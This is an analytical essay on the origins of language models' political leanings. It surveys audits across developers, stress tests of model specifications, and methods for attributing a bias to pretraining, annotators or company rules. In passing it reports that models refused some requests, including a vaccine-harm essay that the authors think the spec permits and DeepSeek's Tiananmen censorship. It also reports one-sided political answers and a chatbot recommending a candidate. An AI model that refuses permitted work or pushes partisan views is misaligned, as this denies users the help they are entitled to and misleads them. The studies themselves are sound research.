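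To limit costs, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, so for most prompts even OpenAI could not see whether its annotators would have disagreed. Kirk and colleagues say that most public preference datasets also include little information about who the raters were or how their instructions defined good answers.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that users of current assistants have no way of knowing who the annotators were or what biases they had. The users may be annotators themselves. ChatGPT sometimes shows a person two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI trains later reward models on the replies. If so, some of the rankings come from users who were not screened and had no written instructions.

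## Differences between developers' models

Most people who ask an assistant about rent control use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The companies behind them don't publish their base models or training text, but researchers can still audit different companies' released models by asking them the same questions and comparing the answers. If Claude usually opened its briefing with the slower growth in rents and Grok with the weak quarterly results, an audit would show that the two have different default leanings.

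Audits measure the models people use, at full size and after all stages of training. But two companies' models differ in corpus, languages, annotators, written rules and system prompts all at once, so an audit can't show which of these made their answers differ.

### How 19 models describe the same people

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, audited 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with no further instructions. A description of Edward Snowden, for example, can give more space to the surveillance he revealed or to the charges against him. The researchers then showed the model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the description portrayed the person.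 They did this in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supports.

To measure political leanings from models' ratings of people, Buyl and colleagues had a language model tag each person with labels adapted from the Manifesto Project, a scheme that political scientists use to code party manifestos. The 61 labels included support for the European Union and opposition to it. A model's score for a label is its average rating of the people with that label. The researchers compared these scores only with one another and did not define a neutral point.

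Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups higher than other models did. Russian models were relatively favorable to people associated with Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese models were especially critical of people who oppose the Chinese government. Ratings also varied with the language of the prompt, leaning toward progressive and pluralist figures in English, French and Spanish, and toward conservative and nationalist ones in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

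The comparison by region mixes these two effects, because the researchers averaged over the languages each model supports. The two models from Arab countries answered only in Arabic and English, so about half of their answers were in Arabic, compared with about one in eight for American and European models. Some of the gap between regions therefore comes from language, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that region and language are closely intertwined. The widest contrast they report has the same problem, because it compares Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders much higher, while the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher.

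Their English-only comparison of American models is better evidence of differences between companies. Google's Gemini was the most favorable to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was relatively favorable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Meta's models resembled Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's resembled Grok.

Each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference in scores may come from the descriptions themselves or from how the models judged them. Using a single judge for all 19 models would have separated these effects, though that judge would have had its own leanings. The results also cover only models from late 2024. All the requests came from a server in Belgium, so the results would not show whether companies treat users elsewhere differently.

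### Language against country of origin

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of the developer's country by giving every model the same prompts in English and Chinese. They took 30 issues concerning China from American news coverage and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese coverage. They combined each issue with 100 writing requests from *IssueBench*, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel, in three framings and both languages. This gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models, two American and two Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the stance of each answer, after it had matched human labels better than five other candidates on 500 test answers.

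The table adds up their figures for the issues concerning China. "Favorable" answers argued only or mostly for the subject of the prompt, and "critical" answers argued only or mostly against it. The rest were neutral or refusals.

| Model | English, favorable | English, critical | Chinese, favorable | Chinese, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 11% | 33% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 12% | 40% | 22% | 33% |
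| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 16% | 34% | 38% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 13% | 27% | 39% | 11% |

In English, the Chinese models were only slightly more favorable than the American ones, and DeepSeek's model was about as critical as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was about twice as likely to write favorably in Chinese as either Chinese model was in English. Waight and colleagues found a similar gap between languages in commercial models. Comparing DeepSeek in Chinese with GPT in English would show a large difference between the companies, mostly because of the language.

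Lim and Röttger compared the effects of prompt language and a model's country of origin across all 60 issues using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The average was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin, so language had a slightly larger effect overall. On many issues concerning the United States, however, country of origin had the larger effect. When the prompts on those issues were in Chinese, about 30% of each Chinese model's answers were critical, up from 19% in English. The American models became slightly less critical.

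The stance labels are harder to interpret on the American issues, because approving of an issue's subject doesn't always mean approving of the United States. One of the 30 issues, for example, is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States. The comparison also includes only two models from each country, so any difference between companies such as Meta and Alibaba contributes to the measured difference between America and China. Lim and Röttger say they can't separate the effects of a model's origin from those of its training data's composition, and that readers should take their findings about origin as descriptive.

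### The lean that most models share

Audits that test models on American politics mostly find that different companies' models lean the same way. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, on divisive political questions that researchers had designed. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased* reprints the Post's article, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Grok and Arya, which their makers market as conservative alternatives, also leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of its answers.

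The test limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary on a news aggregator. This may lead a model to give one argument when it would otherwise give two. The limit can't explain the whole result, because Gemini presented both sides within it, but GPT-5.5 would probably look less one-sided in a full-page briefing.

Another audit from the same spring had a different result for Grok. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. The next table shows these two audits alongside the comparison of American models from 2024.

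| Audit | What it measured | OpenAI's model | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues, late 2024 | Ratings of political figures, compared with other American models | Close to Grok | Most favorable to progressive figures | Most favorable to nationalist figures |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Direction of the answers it judged biased | Left | Left | Mostly right |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Arguments in answers of up to 30 words | Left-leaning arguments only, in 80% of answers | Both sides, in 93% of answers | Left more often than right |

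Some of these results are compatible. The 2024 study measured only relative positions, and a model can be the most conservative of the American ones and still lean left. The Post's results fit this, since Grok also gave the most right-leaning answers in that test. Similarly, Gemini could present both sides in nearly all its answers and lean left in the few that Forum AI counted as biased. But Grok can't lean mostly right and mostly left on the same questions, so either the questions or the versions of the product must have made a difference. A chatbot may answer a question about this week's election news using pages it has just looked up. Forum AI also found that all four chatbots routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, and if those outlets came up in searches, some of the slant came from outside the model.

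Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, two of them openly political products. They report in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that only Grok had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Such quizzes are often criticized for forcing a choice, and Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adds that they have calibration biases of their own. This is a good reason to give more weight to the Post's test, in which the models wrote their own answers, though its 30-word limit is also unlike ordinary use.

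### How each company's models resolve conflicts of values

The audits above compare one or two models per company, so they can't separate a company's habits from the quirks of one release. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI.

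They began with a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs from the list, and for each pair they had a model write a request that an assistant could not answer without favoring one value over the other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs in half. For most pairs they also produced two variants in which the user clearly favored one of the values. This gave them more than 410,000 requests, and they analyzed about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

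For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposed a value (0) to one that strongly favored it (6), and then scored the twelve models' actual answers by matching them to this range. The disagreement on a request *x* is

D(*x*) = the larger of SD(scores on value 1) and SD(scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when D was at least 1.5. A standard deviation can't be more than half the distance between the lowest and highest scores, so at least two models must then be 3 points apart, as far as from strongly favoring a value to neutral. If six models scored 2 and six scored 5, D would be exactly 1.5.

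At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers wrote the requests to be divisive, so these counts show how widely the models can disagree but don't estimate how often they do in ordinary use.

The researchers then used Claude 4 Opus to identify the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others. In many of the 26 categories of values, the models differed clearly by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth and critical thinking. In some categories, including "business effectiveness", models from the same company did not resemble one another.

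The separation between developers is most convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI, with five models each, covering several releases and sizes. It is less convincing for Google and xAI, with one model each. Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. The list of values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude did the scoring, so the method may be better at detecting the values that Claude tends to express.

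Models from the same company also disagreed with one another a great deal. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 26,295 requests remained on which OpenAI's five models had high disagreement, and 20,790 on which Anthropic's did. Unless a company wanted its models to differ, it can't have intended opposite answers to the same request, so many of the choices that models make in an audit are probably ones that no one at the company intended.

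### What a written specification settles

A company's written rules are the closest record outsiders have of its intentions. The constitutions that came out of Anthropic's work are mostly lists of general principles, some drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's Model Spec is much more detailed, with specific rules and worked examples. It was the only detailed specification that was public when Zhang and colleagues did their study.

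Several principles in its April 2025 version apply to gap-filling choices. The assistant should "assume an objective point of view" and not have an agenda, which suggests it shouldn't volunteer an opinion on rent control. If a user asks it to argue one side, it should be willing to present a view from any point on the spectrum. In one example, it writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral commentary. If the purpose of a request is unclear, it should "assume best intentions".

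These rules bar the assistant from recommending rent control unasked, but they don't specify which finding should open the briefing. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case, a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One OpenAI model emphasized social equity and another emphasized the market. The researchers judge that both answers broke the rule on objectivity, although each made a reasonable argument, and they doubt that a neutral answer to such a question always exists. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's colleagues, goes further and thinks that neutrality can't be defined, according to an interview in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

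Rules can also conflict. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal is easy to defend under the principles on factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues think it contradicts the principle on presenting any point of view.

They tested whether such problems explain the disagreement among OpenAI's models. They had three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) check the answers against the Model Spec and used the majority verdict. A failure is an answer that the judges found non-compliant or ambiguous.

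| Requests (1,000 in each sample) | All five models pass | Some pass, some fail | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

When every model fails on a request, the rules probably conflict. Such requests were almost five times as common where OpenAI's models disagreed. When very different answers all pass, the rules don't specify which to give. In one case, all the models rightly refused to explain how to build a firearm, but only some offered other advice on staying safe. Zhang and colleagues treat both conflicting rules and rules that leave such choices open as gaps in the specification.

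But these two cases make up only 23% of the high-disagreement requests. In the other 77%, at least one model followed the rules and at least one didn't. This looks more like a result of uneven training than of a gap in the specification. So a company's specification is imperfect evidence of how even its own models will behave, and a leaning that breaks the rules can hardly have come from them.

The judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Claude flagged 48%, compared with about 36% for each of the other two. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 flagged no problem with an answer that left both out, but Claude judged it inaccurate because of the omission. OpenAI's training presumably depends on similar judgments, so the same specification could produce different leanings depending on the judge.

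### Changes after training

A company can also shift a model's politics quickly through the system prompt. Buyl and colleagues list the system prompt among the design choices that can build in a political view, whether or not the company means to. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, one sentence from the user shifted the answers, and an instruction from the company could well do the same.

Audits often miss system prompts, the instructions that a company adds in its own app. According to AInauten, the Post's testers queried the models through APIs, which usually leave these instructions out. The Post's figures for Grok may therefore describe xAI's model more than the Grok that people talk to on X. If the two differ, a system prompt could partly explain why other audits found Grok further right.

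The shift in Grok that Brookings reports could also have come from a system prompt, but new post-training or a different base model would produce the same quiz results. An auditor could isolate the prompt's effect by asking the same model the same questions with and without it. For this, the company would have to publish the prompt and keep the older model available.

DeepSeek's chatbot is a clearer case of a late change. Lim and Röttger cite a January 2025 Guardian report that it at first answered candidly about Tiananmen Square and later refused. Users had watched it censor its answers in real time, which suggests that a filter was acting on answers the model still produced. In Lim and Röttger's test, DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.7% of the Chinese requests on issues concerning China, although these may all have been less sensitive than Tiananmen.

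Audits also go out of date. To track changes, Sarah Cen and colleagues asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day until the US election of November 2024, collecting more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). Researchers can use these answers to date a change closely and check it against a new release or a news event, but they still can't see what the company altered that day.

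### From a difference to an intention

Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideological stance reflects the worldview of its creators. Their evidence concerns whether the two match, not whether the creators caused the stance, and they write that they did not aim to identify causes. They also didn't measure the creators' views. De Bie describes the models as aligning with what people commonly perceive those views to be, which is a loose standard. A progressive Gemini and a nationalist Grok may seem to match their founders, but the same study put Anthropic's and OpenAI's models close to Grok.

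Buyl and colleagues also suggest that two Chinese models differed because their developers had different aims. Baidu's model was closer to official Chinese positions, perhaps because Baidu was aiming at the domestic market. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was friendlier to the United States and Europe, perhaps because Alibaba wanted to do well on international leaderboards. But in Bladon and Bent's scenarios, a smaller Qwen 2.5 had by far the strongest preference for China of the four Chinese models. The two studies used different tests, model sizes and languages, so they may both be right. Still, auditors who had each seen only one of the studies would have inferred opposite intentions on Alibaba's part.

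The shared left lean is harder still to attribute to what companies want. The companies may all have chosen it, or hired annotators and written rules with similar effects. Their models may equally have inherited it from the same web pages, since the four open corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had nearly the same political profile. A model can also pick up leanings by training on the answers of another company's model, as Bhatia and colleagues showed. Grok and Arya are the most informative cases, because their makers had a commercial reason to avoid the lean, yet both models still showed it on the Post's test. Arya may inherit it from another company's model if Gab, like most small developers, did not pretrain its own. Zhang and colleagues found that when an undecided voter demanded to know whom to vote for, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, an answer xAI is very unlikely to have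 wanted.

A company may want a different lean without training for one, so Grok's example doesn't show that a determined company would fail. Gemini is some evidence that one could succeed. Google's model was the most favorable to progressive figures of the American models in 2024, and in 2026 it gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post. Few web pages argue both sides of a contested question in 30 words, so it is hard to see how the model could have learned this habit from pretraining data alone. Google more likely trained the model to do this or instructed it to, though the two audits measured different things and the change may be smaller than it looks.

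An audit gives better evidence of a developer's decision when the behavior is abrupt, very uniform or unlike anything common in the training text, as with DeepSeek's sudden refusals and Gemini's two-sided answers. The evidence is weaker when a broad, moderate lean appears in most companies' models, or when two models differ by only a few points.

A developer's stated aim also helps in tracing a model's leanings. The German consortium behind Teuken designed its model to reflect European values better than models centered on English, and in the 2024 comparison Teuken's answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers at the progressive end, which is consistent with that aim. But the comparison can't show how the aim took effect, because a consortium that wants European values will also choose more European text, and either the text or the later training could have moved the answers.

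## Whether one source can be called the author

Researchers have traced default leanings to web text, example answers, base models, annotators and company rules. Whether any one of these is the author of a model's choices depends on what "author" means. It could mean the source that, if changed, would have changed the choice, the source that accounts for most of the variation between models, or the people who intended the choice or could have altered it.

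These meanings can identify different sources even for a single leaning. Suppose ten companies' assistants all tend to open a briefing on rent control with the slower growth in rents, the least consistent in 60% of briefings and the most consistent in 95%. All ten learned from much the same web pages, most of which favor rent control, but each company hired its own annotators. If most of the pages had opposed rent control, the assistants would probably have opened with a finding against it, so the choice of opening depended on the corpus. But the corpus can't explain why some assistants do this more often than others, because it was nearly the same for all of them. Most of that variation comes from the annotators. Only people at the companies could have changed the opening, by adding one line to a system prompt to put both findings in the first sentence.

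The difference between the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models came from their base models, but a developer had picked those, almost certainly without thinking of either word. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is "as much a consideration of values as of performance".

### Removing a stage of training

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a different team from the one that stress-tested model specifications, give a precise form to the question of what would have changed a choice. They define the effect of a training stage *S* on the answer to a prompt *x* as

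effect of *S* = γ(*x*, θ) − γ(*x*, θ without *S*)

Here θ is the model's final weights, and "θ without *S*" is the weights it would have had if training had skipped stage *S* and run all the others. The function γ measures the behavior of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer.

Retraining the model without the stage would measure this directly, but that takes too much computation for a large model. The researchers instead take the change each training step made to the weights, estimate how the later steps carried it forward, and add up the results for the stage. They checked the estimates on small models trained in three stages by retraining them with one stage left out at a time. For a model that detects toxic comments, the estimates correlated with the retraining results at 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages. For one that classifies photographs of celebrities,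 the correlations were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84.

The method's possible error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after a stage, so it is least reliable for pretraining. It also needs a full record of the training run, which companies don't publish. The researchers leave open whether it can work on large models.

Even an exact calculation would settle little about pretraining. A model without pretraining could hardly write sentences, so by this definition every choice depends on pretraining. People who ask whether pretraining gave an assistant its view of rent control usually want to know how that view would have changed if the model had been pretrained on different text, and the answer depends on which text they have in mind.

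### Dividing the credit for one choice

Suppose an assistant must open its briefing with either the slower growth in rents (option A) or the weak quarterly results (option B), and would pick each half the time if nothing influenced it. The base model's lean alone would raise A to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the reward-tuning formula with β set to 1, a reward difference of 1.5 in favor of A multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so the reward alone would raise A to 82%. Together, the lean and the reward give odds of 6.7 to 1, or 87%.

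The two separate rises, of 10 and 32 points, add up to 42, but the actual rise is 37. How much of it we attribute to each influence therefore depends on which one we count first.

| Order of counting | Rise credited to pretraining | Rise credited to the reward | Pretraining's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining first | 10 points | 27 points | 27% |
| Pretraining last | 5 points | 32 points | 14% |

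The fact that pretraining happens first doesn't justify giving it the larger share, since the same two influences would produce 87% in either order. On the log-odds scale, the base model contributes 0.41 and the reward 1.50, so pretraining's share is 21% whichever comes first. But someone who reads a hundred briefings sees percentages, and the example gives no reason to prefer either scale for assigning credit.

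One test of an influence is whether removing it would have changed the choice. Suppose the assistant always uses its more probable opening, and it picks A whether it has the base model's lean, the reward, or both. Removing either influence alone would not change the choice, so neither passes the test, even though the assistant would have no preference if both were removed.

So far the example has treated the reward as independent of the base model, but a reward model may inherit its base model's lean. Suppose 0.5 of the reward difference of 1.5 is inherited and the remaining 1.0 comes from the annotators' rankings. Pretraining's share is then 57% if we count it first and 38% if we count it last, even though the assistant behaves exactly as before.

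Crediting the whole 0.5 to pretraining is also questionable. More preference data usually weakens an inherited lean, so the lean would probably have been weaker if the developer had collected more rankings. This part of the reward therefore depends on both what the base model learned and when the developer stopped collecting rankings.

### Lewontin on shares of variance

Geneticists had a version of this argument about heritability, the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for. Some researchers took the heritability of a human trait as a measure of how little a change in environment could affect it. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Richard Lewontin (1974) replied that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why doctors can treat inherited disorders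 of metabolism.

Lewontin's best-known example is about building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin argues that when causes interact, nobody can divide a single result between them. Researchers who notice this often switch to dividing up the variation in a population, then treat the answer as if it were about causes.

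The shares of variation describe only the population that the researchers studied. Lewontin imagines two genotypes that do equally well on average over all temperatures, but one does better in the cold and the other in the heat. A study of a mostly cold region would find a strong effect of genotype and hardly any interaction between genotype and temperature, and neither finding would hold over the full range of temperatures.

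The reward-tuning formula produces the same problem. Suppose four companies use two base models, one that picks option A 40% of the time and one that picks it 60%. For each base model, one company trains with a smaller reward difference in favor of A and another with a larger one. The table compares a group of companies whose reward differences vary widely with a group whose reward differences are similar, and the average is 1.5 in both groups.

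| Reward differences | Choice of A, 40% base model | Choice of A, 60% base model | Variance due to base model | Variance due to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 40% and 93% | 60% and 97% | 6% | 91% |
| 1.25 and 1.75 | 70% and 79% | 84% and 90% | 71% | 27% |

The base models and the formula are the same in both groups, but pretraining accounts for 6% of the variance in one and 71% in the other. The small remainder is the interaction. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance, as Lewontin warned. For example, if the four companies in the second group all dropped reward tuning, their assistants would choose A 40% or 60% of the time, and the variance would nearly double.

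Lewontin makes an exception for causes that add, so that the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment. In that case the analysis does measure how each cause works. The formula is additive in log-odds as long as the reward is independent of the base model, so the exception does not apply when the reward model inherits the base model's lean. Even when it does apply, the shares depend on how much the companies differ, and pretraining's share would still go from 7% in the first group to 72% in the second.

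Claims that pretraining explains most of a model's leanings depend on which models and tuning data were compared. Itzhak and colleagues found that biases group more by base model than by tuning data, but only for the base models and tuning sets they crossed. With two more similar base models, or tuning data that covered the subject of the test, the grouping could have reversed. Christian and colleagues attribute 27% of the variance in reward models' token rankings to the base model, using ten models built on either Gemma or Llama. (The match with the 27% in the worked example is a coincidence.) If all ten had used Llama, the base model's share would have been zero, even though every one of them might have inherited Llama's leaning toward "Freedom".

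Pretraining data could be the main reason most models lean left even if it explains only a small share of the differences between them. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had nearly the same political profile, and a cause that every model shares cannot explain differences between models.

*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, but argues that analysis of variance measures this badly. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for confusing an effect with the measurable factor behind it. Treating the effect of a base model as the effect of its pretraining text would be the same mistake.

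Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the result for each combination of genotype and environment. He thought this impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. It is much easier with language models, since researchers can copy a base model and tune each copy differently. Itzhak and colleagues' scores for OLMo and T5 on each tuning set form a small table of this kind, which is more informative than a single percentage credited to pretraining would be.

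Tam found an interaction that would appear in such a table but not in a share. She shifted the activations of the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B by the same amount, in a direction linked to tweets attacking Biden. The base model then continued a sentence about federal diversity programs by calling them "a joke", while the assistant described what the programs were designed to promote. How much the partisan material from pretraining affects the text therefore depends on post-training.

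### The corpus and the people who selected it

The pretraining corpus has a good claim to be called the author because it supplies most of what an assistant can say about rent control, including the arguments. Base models' stances resemble those of their training text, and Ceron and colleagues start from the view that models learn mostly in pretraining and that post-training mostly refines the result, unless developers set out to change the model's values. Christian and colleagues add that pretraining data outweigh preference data by many orders of magnitude. That may help explain why inherited leanings last, but the amount of data doesn't measure how much each source shaped a stance. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 10,000 pairs of opposing answers were enough to overturn Llama's stance on abortion.

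Someone also selected the text, and a developer can still change the selection late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about AI behavior in the last 9% or the last 1% of base-model training changed the base model more than adding them throughout. A developer who dislikes what a model has learned from the web can therefore change the mix without restarting training.

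But selecting a corpus is a very indirect way of choosing an assistant's answers. Nobody at a company reads hundreds of billions of tokens, and an engineer who sets a quality filter decides what counts as well-written text, not what the assistant will say about rents.

### The annotators and their instructions

Annotators are the only people in the process who compare two actual answers and choose the better one. If they consistently prefer briefings that open with the slower growth in rents, the assistant will probably learn to open that way, whatever the company thinks about housing.

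How much of this is the annotators' own choice depends on the role the company gives them. When their job is to apply the designers' judgment, the choice is mostly the designers'. Coyne quotes a 2020 OpenAI study that defined a good summary "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers'. In a 2022 DeepMind study, annotators checked answers against specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. An annotator applying that rule decides whether an answer breaks it, but not whether the model should avoid financial advice.

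Even when annotators are free to use their own judgment, as Anthropic's early ones mostly were, the company chooses how to combine their answers. Suppose 11 of 20 annotators prefer the more cautious of two briefings. If the company records only the majority verdict, the reward model learns that the cautious briefing is better, but if it records that 55% preferred it, the reward model learns that the two are nearly equal. The same opinions could therefore produce assistants with quite different habits.

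### The developer and what it foresaw

The developer chose or accepted every other input. It selected the text, hired the annotators or bought their rankings, wrote the instructions and decided when the model was ready. It can also change a leaning after training. When Bladon and Bent gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 a one-sentence system message telling it to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, the odds that it would call China's action more justified fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

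A developer that can change a model's choice did not necessarily intend that choice, as Grok's recommendation of Kamala Harris suggests. The detailed results for 01.AI's Yi look just as accidental. In Bladon and Bent's scenarios, its chat version favored China over the United States at about 4 to 1 but Canada over China at about 6 to 1. It seems unlikely that anyone set out to produce this pattern, though some of it may be noise.

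Training can also shift a model's political score when the training data aren't about politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on the test, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data made no difference. The study covered only a few models and a forced-choice test, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the stances in the training examples did matter when models wrote their own answers. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model to write better emails may also change its political score, and would have no reason to check.

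The developer has the best claim to be called the author if that means whoever could have changed the lean, but a much weaker claim if it means whoever intended it. Developers can also accept a lean to different degrees. A company that tests its assistant on rent control, sees the lean and releases the model anyway has accepted it more fully than a company that never tested for it.

### Defaults that someone specified and defaults nobody chose

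Many defaults may have no author in the sense of someone who intended them. Tam asks whether models' outputs are deliberate, incidental or "artifacts of a training pipeline that no one fully controls". She points out that learning the arguments about abortion doesn't settle whether a model's answer begins with rights or risks, or whether it runs to one paragraph or five. Each of these choices can favor a side, and no company could write a rule for every such choice.

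But specified defaults, which a developer has written down and trained the model to follow, do have an author. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, is part of Claude's training data. It also reports that Claude models use the document to produce more training data, partly by simulating conversations to which its guidelines apply. When a model follows a guideline because of this training, the people who wrote the guideline both intended the behavior and made a difference to it.

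A developer can write a rule without the model reliably following it. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and the company promises to be open about the gaps. It also expects training to produce habits it did not aim for. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes a passage about using "it" for Claude, in which Anthropic says the model may come to prefer another word "even if we don't target this".

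A single answer can contain both kinds of default. If ChatGPT ends a briefing on rent control without a recommendation, that is probably a specified default, since OpenAI's Model Spec asks for objectivity. But if its briefings nearly always open with the slower growth in rents, that pattern may come from the web pages, the example answers, the annotators' taste or some combination of these, without anyone having chosen it.

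A written rule is good evidence of what a company intended but weaker evidence of what caused the model's behavior, because the model might have behaved the same way without it. A base model trained mostly on encyclopedias, for example, might also avoid recommendations. The company could test whether the rule was the cause by training a second copy of the model with a rewritten rule and checking whether that copy makes recommendations. Outsiders can sometimes do a rougher version of this test when a company revises its published specification, but a new release usually changes the training data at the same time.

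A company can also adopt a default it didn't originally choose. Suppose auditors find that an assistant nearly always mentions slower rent growth first, and the company discusses the finding and adds a rule to keep the habit. The rule doesn't change where the first model's habit came from, but the company has now specified it for the next model.
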